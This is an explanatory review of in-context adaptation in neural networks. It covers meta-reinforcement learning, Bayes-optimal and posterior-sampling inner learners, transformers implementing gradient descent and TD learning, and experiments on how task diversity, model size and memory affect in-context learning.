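# How In-Context Adaptation Scales with Model Size, Memory and Task Diversity

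## In-context adaptation and how its growth is measured

In-context adaptation occurs when a network improves at a task during use by drawing on experience held in memory, while its weights stay unchanged. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In most machine learning, all of the learning happens through these adjustments. After the system acts, an algorithm such as gradient descent changes the weights slightly so that the system performs slightly better. Some networks keep improving after training ends. For example, an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) may fail at an unfamiliar task on its first attempt, succeed on its third and find a shorter route on its fifth, all with the same weights.

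Researchers do not yet know whether in-context adaptation keeps growing with more parameters, longer memory and a wider range of training tasks. The answer is relevant to a dispute in AI safety, where some optimists argue that a learner that arises inside a trained network will stay weak compared with the training that produced it. Steady growth with scale, rather than an early plateau, would be evidence against their view.

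### How fixed weights can support learning

The simplest case is a two-armed bandit, a gambling problem with two levers, called arms, and unknown odds. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which one arm pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. The better arm is chosen at random at the start of each episode, and the agent then has 100 pulls. An agent that always pulls the same arm averages 0.5 per pull over many episodes, no better than pulling at random.

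A record of the episode so far helps. At every step, the network of Wang and colleagues received its previous action and the reward that followed. The network was also recurrent, meaning that it passed a set of activations (temporary numbers recomputed at every step) from one step to the next, so traces of earlier pulls could persist.

The left arm is three times as likely to give a reward when it is the better arm as when it is the worse one. By Bayes' rule, each reward from the left arm triples the odds that it is better, and each unrewarded pull divides them by three. Pulls of the right arm have the opposite effect. The invented episode below lists the history the network would receive and the belief an ideal player would hold after each pull.

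| Pull | Arm | Reward | Probability that left is the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | left | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | left | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 0.04 |
| 6 | right | 0 | 0.10 |

The player switches to the right arm after the third pull and stays there after the sixth pull fails, because one failure does not outweigh the earlier evidence. The player needs only a running count, which goes up by one after a reward on the left or a failure on the right and down by one otherwise, and pulls left when the count is above zero. Fixed weights can store the rule for updating the count because it never changes, while the activations can hold the count itself, which changes with every pull. A real network need not compute exactly this sum, but it likewise keeps the fixed rule in its weights and the changing state in its activations.

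There are thus two learning processes. Outer training, usually by gradient descent, changes the network's weights over thousands of episodes or more. The inner learner is the learning procedure that the trained network carries out in its activations while in use, and it may need only a handful of pulls. The two can differ greatly. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let the odds drift during each episode, slowly in some and quickly in others. They fitted a standard learning rule to the frozen agent's choices and found a higher effective learning rate in the fast-changing episodes. The outer algorithm's learning rate could not have caused this difference, because they had set it to zero for testing.

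The inner learner also inherits the assumptions of its training tasks. In the running count, a reward on the left is evidence against the right, which is correct only when the two arms are linked. Agents that Wang and colleagues trained on linked arms did worse on bandits with independent arms than agents trained on independent ones. One could object that the linked-arm agent hardly learns at all, because there are only two possible tasks and it works out which one it faces. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar hypothesis about the early work in general, that the network identifies the most similar training task and acts as if it were in that one. This is a large part of why the range of training tasks matters as well as the size of the network.

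### The objective that makes learning pay

A trial is one attempt at a task. An episode is a series of trials on the same task, with memory kept between them. In a bandit task a trial is a single pull, and in a maze it is one run towards the target. Usage varies, and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reverses the two terms, so its "trial" contains several "episodes".

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is reinforcement learning over many tasks that rewards an agent for learning each task quickly. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, outer training searches for the weights θ that achieve

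$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (x_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here 𝒟 is a probability distribution over tasks, m is the task for one episode, and x, a and r are the observation, action and reward at each step up to the last, T. The policy π assigns probabilities to the next action based on the whole history H of the episode, whereas an ordinary policy might use only the current observation. Duan and colleagues maximise nearly the same sum but give later rewards somewhat less weight.

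This objective rewards learning because the sum runs over every trial in the episode and the history carries over between trials, resetting only when a new task begins. In the bandit, the first pull earns 0.5 on average whatever the agent does. An agent with memory can then repeat an arm that gave a reward and switch from one that did not, which raises the expected reward of the second pull to 0.625. With more evidence, the expected reward per pull rises towards 0.75. An agent whose memory is cleared after each pull stays at 0.5. Weights that use the history therefore earn more reward, so outer training favours them. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs and left everything else in place, performance fell to chance.

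The objective can make it worthwhile to give up immediate reward for information. Wang and colleagues built a bandit with eleven arms and only five pulls. One target arm paid 5, nine others paid 1, and the eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, with the amount indicating which arm was the target. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and the target from then on. Its first pull earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a player who tries the other ten arms in random order until the target turns up. Over the whole episode, the agent earns about 20.6 on average and the other player 11.

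### From meta-RL to "in-context reinforcement learning"

Wang and colleagues trace their reinforcement learning method to 2001 work by Sepp Hochreiter and others, who trained recurrent networks on families of related prediction problems. Those networks received the correct answer after each step and could improve on new problems without changing their weights. In reinforcement learning, the network receives only the reward for the action it took, so the inner learner must also explore.

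Wang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, and Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, published the reinforcement-learning version in the same month of 2016. Duan and colleagues called the outer process "slow" and the inner one "fast". Their inner learners came close to hand-designed bandit algorithms but fell visibly short in the hardest setting. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected an average of 439 units of reward, against 464 for the Gittins index, a strong classical method. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent the better learner, but outer training by reinforcement had failed to find it. This means a weak inner learner is not, by itself, evidence that the network is incapable of a better one.

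The current name, "in-context reinforcement learning", came later. Moeini and colleagues credit it to *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which recorded the full learning histories of ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on many tasks and trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict each next action from the history before it. When the context was long enough to span several attempts, the transformer learned to reproduce the improvement as well as the behaviour, and it could then improve at new tasks without changes to its weights. The definition has since become stricter in one respect. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) require the context to carry evidence that improves later decisions, which excludes an agent that merely conditions on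 a prompt.

### Three quantities that can rise separately

"Adaptation improves with scale" can mean at least three things: the first-trial (zero-shot) score rises, the gain from later trials grows, or later trials help on more tasks, including some where they previously made no difference.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) studies one large agent that adapts in context, and its method separates zero-shot from few-shot performance reasonably well. The team gave the agent a set number of trials on a task kept out of training and recorded its score on the last trial. This is the zero-shot score if there was one trial and the few-shot score if there were several. It makes sense to measure the zero-shot score in a separate one-trial episode, because an agent that expects more trials may spend the first one exploring. The team divided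 each reward by what the agent achieved after further training on the test tasks, so a score of 1 means the agent did as well as it did after that training. The shortfall is one minus the score.

Some invented numbers show how a larger model can score higher without adapting better.

| Model | First trial | Fifth trial | Gain | Share of first-trial shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 33% |
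| Large, version A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Large, version B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 38% |

Version A beats the small model on every trial but gains less from experience on both measures. Its advantage comes from in-weights learning, meaning answers or skills already stored in the parameters. Version B is harder to judge because it gains fewer points than the small model but removes a larger share of what was left to gain, and there is no neutral way to choose between the two measures. These averages also don't show how gains vary across tasks. A mean gain of 0.20 could be a gain of 0.20 on every task, or a jump from 0 to 1 on a fifth of them and no gain on the rest. The Adaptive Agents Team therefore reports percentiles across tasks. A rise in the 20th percentile means improvement near the bottom of the range, where failures can be missed in an average.

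In Duan and colleagues' small mazes, the agent's successful runs averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, and the second path was no longer than the first in 92% of mazes. In mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180 steps to 152, and the second path was no longer than the first in 71% of mazes. The agent saved more steps in the larger mazes (28, compared with 13) but a smaller proportion of the path (about 16%, compared with 25%).

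Language models show the same separation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a model's prediction error falls between the 50th and 500th tokens (words or word fragments) of a text. The drop was about the same in tiny models as in models with 13 billion parameters, although the larger models predicted better overall. This is perhaps partly because the larger models already predicted better by the 50th token; *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that larger models improve more quickly at early positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard model with a "looped" one that applies one block of layers twice. The looped model improved more between early and late tokens but still predicted worse at the end of the text.

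### What a scaling law is, and what it takes to establish one

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to some measure of scale, such as parameters, data or computation. Most are power laws. For the shortfall the simplest form is

$$1 - y = a\,x^{-k},$$

where y is the score, x is the scale, and a and k are constants to fit. Each tenfold increase in x then divides the shortfall by the same factor. Taking logarithms gives log(1 − y) = log a − k log x, which is a straight line with slope −k when both axes are logarithmic. Plotting −log(1 − y) turns the picture over so that better performance is higher up.

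These axes also show whether adaptation grows with model size. Suppose one line shows first-trial scores and another shows fifth-trial scores. The vertical distance between them is the logarithm of the factor by which four extra trials shrink the shortfall. If the lines are parallel, larger models cut the shortfall by the same factor as small ones, even though both scores rise with size. The proportional benefit of experience grows with size only if the fifth-trial line is steeper.

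The ranking of models can also change depending on whether they are compared at equal training steps or equal compute. A larger network does more arithmetic at each step, so it gets more total computation when all models train for the same number of steps. In a compute-matched comparison, every model uses the same number of arithmetic operations.

Two models cannot establish a scaling law, because a straight line passes through any two points on any axes. Suppose that a 10-million-parameter agent scores 0.60 and a 100-million-parameter agent scores 0.80. Several curves fit these scores, and they predict different results at one billion parameters. If the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 follows a power law, it halves again and the score is 0.90. If the shortfall follows a power law that levels off at 0.15, the score is about 0.84 and barely rises after that. If the score rises by 0.20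 with each tenfold increase in size, it reaches 1. Testing a third model, and preferably a fourth, would help to choose between these curves.

Different curves may fit the same scaling results about equally well. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Those that reported how many data points they fitted used from four to several hundred, with no consensus on how far beyond the data a fit can be extended. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed synthetic results that two power-law curves fit almost equally well, each within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the training range, the estimates from the two curves of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance differed by a factor of about 75. In four sets of published results, curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit differed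 by factors of 14 to 146. These fits included a floor, a level of error that no amount of scale removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, warns that a mistake about the floor distorts the estimated slope. It recommends fitting the curve on smaller runs and checking it against a larger one.

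## What theory says an in-context learner can achieve

In the two-armed bandit, fixed weights could encode the best possible learning rule, and theory extends this to tasks in general. If outer training reaches the best achievable score, the agent behaves like a Bayesian learner whose prior is the training distribution over tasks and who updates on the history. Separate results show that transformers can carry out particular learning algorithms in their activations. Both kinds of result show what is possible, but training may not achieve it.

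### The Bayesian optimum

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, begin with an agent that only makes predictions. Each episode has a task θ, which occurs with probability P(θ) and which the network never sees. The network gives a probability to each possible next observation, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average loss of a strategy π over all tasks and observation sequences x is

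$$-\sum_{x} P(x)\,\log \pi(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta).$$

This is smallest when π equals P, so the best prediction after a history $x_{<t}$ is

$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

Each task contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable that task is given the history (its posterior probability). Among the training episodes that begin with a given history, the tasks occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A network that correctly predicts what comes next in those episodes therefore makes the Bayesian prediction, even if nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

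When the agent acts for reward, the best action after each history is the one with the highest expected total reward for the rest of the episode, averaged over the tasks in the same proportions. An agent that always takes this action is Bayes-optimal.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) includes a bandit task in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own hidden probability, and 0 otherwise. These probabilities are independent, and at the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s rewards and f failures, an arm's expected reward on the next pull is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). For example, if the agent pulls the left arm twice and gets one reward and one failure, that arm's expected reward is 1/2.

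| After | Expected payoff, left | Expected payoff, right |
|---|---|---|
| no pulls | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| left pays | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| left fails | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both arms now have an expected payoff of 1/2, but with two pulls remaining the agent should choose right, because it knows less about that arm. If right pays, its expected payoff rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If right fails, the agent goes back to left. This plan earns 1/2 + ½(2/3 + 1/2), or about 1.08, on average. Starting with left earns 1/2 + ½(3/5 + 1/2) = 1.05. With only one pull remaining, the choice makes no difference. Exploration is worth more when more pulls remain, but DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did not explore more when it had more trials.

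A different prior can reverse the choice. In another of Mikulik and colleagues' bandits, the expected payoffs before any pulls are 2/3 for the left arm and 1/3 for the right. After the same reward and failure on the left, that arm's expected payoff falls to 0.60, which is still higher than the right arm's, so the agent should stay on the left.

Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20-step episodes of ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough for the researchers to compute the Bayes-optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost identically to Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

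The team also compared the two kinds of agent internally by training another network to translate one's memory state into the other's. When they translated the trained network's state into the ideal agent's, the ideal agent produced nearly the same outputs from it as the trained network had. The reverse translation sometimes failed, probably because the network stores "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" differently, while the ideal agent stores the same counts for both. The match in behaviour is more convincing than the match between states, which is weak evidence by itself because untrained networks often matched about as well.

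These tasks were easy partly because the network could treat many histories alike. After 20 coin tosses, for example, there are more than a million possible histories but only 21 possible counts of heads. Ortega and colleagues point out that when no two histories are equivalent, the number the network must tell apart grows exponentially with their length. Their result also assumes that the network can represent the optimal strategy and that training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either assumption may fail on more complex tasks.

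### Tasks inside and outside the prior

Over the training distribution, no learner with the same information can earn more reward on average than the Bayes-optimal agent. This includes a learner that runs gradient descent afresh on each new task. Nothing in the theory therefore requires an inner learner to be weaker than the process that trained it, at least on tasks like those in training. (The guarantee is about averages. A rule such as "always pull left" will beat the ideal agent whenever left happens to be the better arm.)

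For prediction, the ideal predictor's loss is also bounded on each individual task. In Ortega and colleagues' setting, its total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, is at most log(1/P(θ)), where P(θ) is the task's prior probability. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, this limit is about 10 bits for a sequence of any length. With a million tasks it is about 20 bits, so a thousandfold increase in the number of tasks adds only about 10 bits.

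An agent that has to find the information itself can need far more trials. If only one of a thousand levers pays out, even an ideal player needs about 500 pulls on average to find it.

The bound becomes infinite when P(θ) is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the evidence, so a task with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Consider an agent trained only on the linked bandit, where one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. If both arms of a new bandit give a reward with probability 0.25, a Bayesian agent with the training prior can never conclude that both are poor. Its belief about which arm is the poor one keeps switching between the two. Such an agent also does not become more cautious in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as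 if the uncertainty were known.

Real networks may still succeed on such tasks without a guarantee. How a network handles histories unlike those in training depends on how it generalises, and small experiments have found trained models that depart from the Bayesian answer. Moeini and colleagues describe a test in which Laskin and colleagues' agents faced new bandits designed so that the best policies from training would do badly. The agents did nearly as well as standard bandit algorithms. Moeini and colleagues consider the stronger generalisation of recent agents an unsolved problem.

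The prior also need not come from designed tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, must repeatedly return to some memory state. The stretches between these returns act like separate tasks. In-context learning can therefore arise without anyone intending it, and developers have little control over what the network learns to learn.

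### Posterior sampling

Some in-context learners train by imitation instead of reward. A teacher that knows the task supplies the best action, and the network learns to predict that action from the history alone. Ortega and colleagues show that this training has a different optimum, called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling. The agent picks a task at random, with each task weighted by its posterior probability, and takes the best action for that task.

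In the worked example, Thompson sampling chooses each arm half the time, because the two arms are equally likely to be the better one. The Bayes-optimal agent always chooses the right-hand arm. An agent that perfectly imitates a teacher who knows the answer therefore explores slightly less well than one trained perfectly on reward. However, Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayes-optimal policy as far harder to learn than Thompson sampling.

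*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks trained this way sample from a posterior. It studied the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best arm from a record of pulls and rewards. Earlier theory had shown that DPT is a posterior sampler if the network is expressive enough and the training data are unlimited.

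In the first test, the team sorted histories from lowest reward to highest, or replaced individual rewards while keeping each arm's total the same. Neither change should affect the choice of arm, because a posterior sampler in these bandits uses only each arm's number of pulls and total reward.

In the second test, the network simulated future pulls and rewards. A Bayesian learner's action probabilities after these pulls should, on average, equal its current ones, because it would already have accounted for any predictable shift. DPT does not predict rewards, so the team built two variants that do.

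All three models failed the first test in every setting, and the two variants failed the second in all but two settings. Even so, the variant trained to continue Thompson sampling's histories made decisions about as good as Thompson sampling's in one family of bandits. When DPT and one variant were rebuilt so that the order of the history could not affect them, they passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others.

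These results are evidence against exact posterior sampling, but weaker evidence of poor learning. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough for a small but consistent deviation to produce a failure. Sorted histories are also unlike most training histories. One variant predicts the reward of the *best* arm, so its simulated futures may be too favourable, and even a perfect version might fail the second test. The variant trained on Thompson sampling's histories does not have this problem, but it failed too. Chen and colleagues tested only one small, four-layer architecture, and only on bandits, so the study does not show whether larger models come closer to the ideal.

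### Gradient descent in the activations

The Bayesian results describe what an ideal agent does without specifying how a network might do it. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose a mechanism for linear regression, where the context holds example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the network must predict y for a new input x. Starting from a weight of zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error with step size η gives the prediction

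$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention layer can compute the same sum. Attention combines information from earlier positions, weighting each position by how well it matches the current one. Here, the weight on yᵢ is the product of xᵢ and x. This requires linear attention, which leaves out the softmax (the normalising step) of a standard transformer. Each additional layer can perform another gradient step.

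For example, suppose the context holds the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.2 and the new input is 3. The correct answer is 6. One layer predicts 3, two layers predict 4.5 and three predict 5.25, so each layer halves the remaining error.

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses that whether training can find them is a separate question. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this in the simplest case by training a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. The trained weights matched the construction, once they allowed for equivalent ways of writing the same solution.

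With more layers, the trained networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the error surface. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses curvature directly and can need far fewer steps. Researchers therefore disagree about which algorithm transformers learn, even for linear regression.

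The evidence that large language models learn in context by gradient descent is weaker still. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. They trained small networks specifically on regression, whereas language models learn from text and use standard attention. Dai and colleagues (2023) claimed that GPT models also implicitly perform gradient descent. However, *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models, which do not learn in context, scored about as high as trained ones on measures of similarity to gradient descent, so those measures cannot establish the claim.

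### Reinforcement learning algorithms in the activations

For reinforcement learning, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) constructed transformer weights that implement Thompson sampling and two algorithms that explore by favouring uncertain actions. They also proved that a transformer trained to imitate an algorithm's histories learns to behave like that algorithm. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, object that the constructed weights are overly complicated and that there is no evidence training can find them.

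Wang, Chandra and Zhang study the narrower problem of estimating how much reward will follow from each state when the agent's behaviour is fixed. A reward k steps further ahead counts γᵏ times as much, where γ is below 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning solves it by moving each state's estimate towards the next reward plus γ times the estimate for the following state. Earlier work found weights that make each layer of a linear transformer perform one round of TD updates on the data in its context.

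The 2025 paper proves that the predictions of such a transformer approach the true values as the number of layers, L, increases. The error is at most γᴸ times the largest value, or about 4% of it when γ = 0.9 and L = 30.

It also proves that, as the number of layers goes to infinity, these weights become a global minimiser of the pretraining loss. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the loss is the size of the average update that training would make, so any weights at which training would stop, good or bad, also minimise it. The proof shows that training would stay at the TD weights once there, but not that it would reach them.

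The experiments provide some of the missing evidence. Averaged across 20 runs, the trained weights of a 30-layer network matched the TD solution apart from mild noise. Outer training produced the same weights when it used complete sums of future rewards instead of TD updates. The inner learner's algorithm can therefore differ from the one used to train it.

The proof covers only models with linear attention, the same weights in every layer and most of those weights fixed at zero. The context must list every state with its average successor. The whole analysis concerns predicting reward rather than choosing actions, so it leaves out exploration.

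### Structural limits

An in-context learner can use only what its memory holds. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced their recurrent networks with ones that saw only the last few steps, performance fell sharply. Extending the window to the whole episode restored almost all of the performance on some tasks, while on others the gains levelled off at shorter windows. A longer memory relaxes this limit directly. A larger model can also help if it is a recurrent network, because it compresses the past into a fixed number of activations.

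The second limit is the amount of computation per step. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers before each output. In the regression example, three layers leave an eighth of the original error however many times the same two examples appear in the context. By contrast, outer training can run for more steps. Increasing model size relaxes this limit mainly by adding depth, because wider layers do not add sequential steps. A language model can also get more computation by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, though this uses up context.

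What the agent has learned also disappears when the context ends. In Ortega and colleagues' training procedure, memory resets before every task, so the agent starts each one with the same prior. Outer training, by contrast, accumulates changes across tasks. Longer memory delays the loss, but scaling model size, memory or task diversity doesn't prevent it. Keeping what was learned would require storing it outside the context or changing the weights.

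Greater task diversity widens the prior, so fewer new tasks fall outside it, but it relaxes none of these limits. It can also tighten the other limits, because an agent with more possible tasks to tell apart may need more memory and computation. An experiment that increases task diversity while keeping the network and its memory fixed could therefore find a plateau that a larger network or longer memory would remove.

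## Small controlled experiments on task diversity, model size and memory

Small supervised problems, in which the context holds example inputs with their correct answers, are the easiest setting for testing whether outer training finds a good inner learner. Researchers can change the number of training tasks, the size of the network or the length of the context while holding everything else fixed. In the simplest problems, they can also calculate the best possible answer. But these problems leave out much of what makes reinforcement learning hard. The network is given the examples, so it does not have to explore, and it faces no delayed rewards or long chains of decisions. These experiments therefore test only the part of in-context adaptation that involves drawing the right conclusion from evidence already in memory.

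### A threshold in the number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with eight input numbers. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight weights, and the answer to an input x is the weighted sum w·x plus random noise. The network receives a sequence of 16 examples from one task and predicts each answer from the examples before it.

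Before training, the team drew a pool of M task vectors from a normal distribution. The largest pools held about a million tasks. The team trained the network only on those M tasks, with fresh inputs and noise every time, then tested it on new task vectors from the same distribution.

Two reference estimators show what the network might learn. The pool estimator, which the team calls dMMSE, is the Bayesian answer if the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. It averages the pool's vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far:

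$$\hat w_{\text{pool}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer if w can be any vector from the normal distribution:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their answers and I is the identity matrix.

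An invented example with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the pool holds two tasks, with weights −1 and 1, and the new task has weight 0.5. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments. Every input is 1, and every answer happens to be 0.5.

| Examples seen | Pool estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

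When a task is not in the training pool, the pool estimator settles on the nearest training task and puts more weight on that wrong answer as examples are added, whereas ridge regression approaches the correct one.

With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the team's main transformer, which had eight layers, behaved like the pool estimator. It was close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the pool grew, its predictions converged on those of ridge regression, with far fewer tasks than the pool estimator needed.

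This change in performance was smooth, so Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training on more sequences from the same tasks. With pools of up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra data moved the network away from ridge regression, as one would expect if it were specialising in those tasks. With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, extra data moved it closer to ridge regression, including on new tasks. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of sequences per training step or the number of steps. More data therefore improved performance on new tasks only when the pool was varied enough, and otherwise made it worse.

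### Why solving new tasks means departing from the Bayesian answer

The pool estimator is the Bayesian optimum for the training pool, so it has the lowest possible training loss, but it assigns zero probability to every other task. The transformers that solved new tasks could do so only because outer training had not reached this optimum, and their training loss was therefore higher.

Even a pool of 32,768 tasks is not dense enough to make the two estimators agree. On new tasks, the pool estimator was still much worse than ridge regression, while the transformer matched ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. There, a transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better than the pool estimator. One trained on 1,024 tasks beat the pool estimator but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

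Another possibility is that the network remembers the pool imprecisely, in a way that happens to cover nearby tasks. To test this, the team replaced each training task in the pool estimator with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this estimator.

The team suspects that something in training favours solutions other than the pool estimator but does not identify the cause. Simplicity may be part of it, since a pool of 32,768 tasks contains about 262,000 numbers and ridge regression needs none of them. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a wider prior than the training pool supplies, so "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means only that the network departs from the prior it was trained on.

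### What moves the threshold

The threshold rose slowly as the problem became harder, roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. It was about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 input numbers, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the pool estimator fell further behind as inputs were added. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

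Larger networks had higher thresholds, up to a point. A small four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, though it was less accurate overall than the main model. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the main model had no effect. Larger networks probably have higher thresholds because they can store more of the pool. With 2¹³ tasks, for example, extra data moved the small model towards ridge regression and the main model away from it. An experiment that enlarges the network but keeps the pool fixed may therefore understate what the larger network could learn from a more varied pool.

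### From memorising to general learning

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar transition in image classification. The team made many tasks out of one set of labelled images, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each task applied its own random linear transformation to the pixels and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer saw 100 images from one task and predicted each image's label from the labelled images before it. The team measured learning as the gain in accuracy from the first prediction to the last.

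When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them. It was accurate from the first image and gained nothing from further examples. With more tasks, its accuracy improved over the sequence on training tasks but not on new ones, which suggests it was identifying which memorised task it faced. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks, it also improved on new tasks, including ones made from a different set of images.

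Network size also mattered, because the transformer generalised to new tasks only when both the network and the pool of tasks were large. An ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time could fit a number of tasks roughly proportional to its size. Beyond a certain size and number of tasks, the transformer could fit a seemingly unlimited number, because it no longer had to store them.

This seems to conflict with the regression experiments, where extra capacity raised the threshold. Both results make sense if a network needs a minimum size to run a general learning procedure, and extra capacity beyond that makes memorising easier. The regression networks may already have been above the minimum. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

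The transition was often abrupt. At around 6,000 tasks, almost all training runs that differed only in their random starting point either memorised or generalised. Averaging these runs would suggest gradual progress, even though no single run progressed gradually. The transition was smoother on Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing.

The resulting learner compared well with gradient descent. The table shows accuracy on the 100th image for a transformer trained on tasks made from MNIST and for a classifier trained from scratch on each task. Guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

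| Test images | Transformer, in context | Gradient descent from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

An inner learner can therefore beat gradient descent when examples are scarce, even on kinds of image that were not in its training data. The comparison is narrow, however, because gradient descent made only one pass through the 99 examples, and it usually gets many passes over far more data. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that in-context learners still have difficulty processing the millions of examples that ordinary learning algorithms can use. Both methods also performed poorly on photographs and house numbers. The transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% when the team replaced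 the raw pixels in its input with features from a network already trained on photographs.

### Memory state and parameter count

Kirsch and colleagues suspected that an inner learner is limited mainly by its state, the information the network can carry from earlier examples to the next prediction. A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, but a transformer stores activations for every earlier position, so its state grows with the number of layers, their width and the length of the sequence.

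The team trained several architectures at a range of sizes and found that state size predicted learning ability better than parameter count did. Models with equal state learned about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different. State and parameter count grow at different rates in a standard recurrent network, where doubling the activations doubles the state but roughly quadruples the parameters. In the MNIST test above, a recurrent network of this kind reached only 25%.

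The evidence suggests that state matters but does not isolate it as the cause. Adding layers to a transformer increases its state, parameters and computation together. Larger recurrent networks were also harder to train, so some of their weakness may come from outer training rather than a lack of memory. Accuracy on the final image kept rising with longer training and test sequences, but longer sequences supply more examples as well as more state. The safest conclusion is that parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale for an inner learner.

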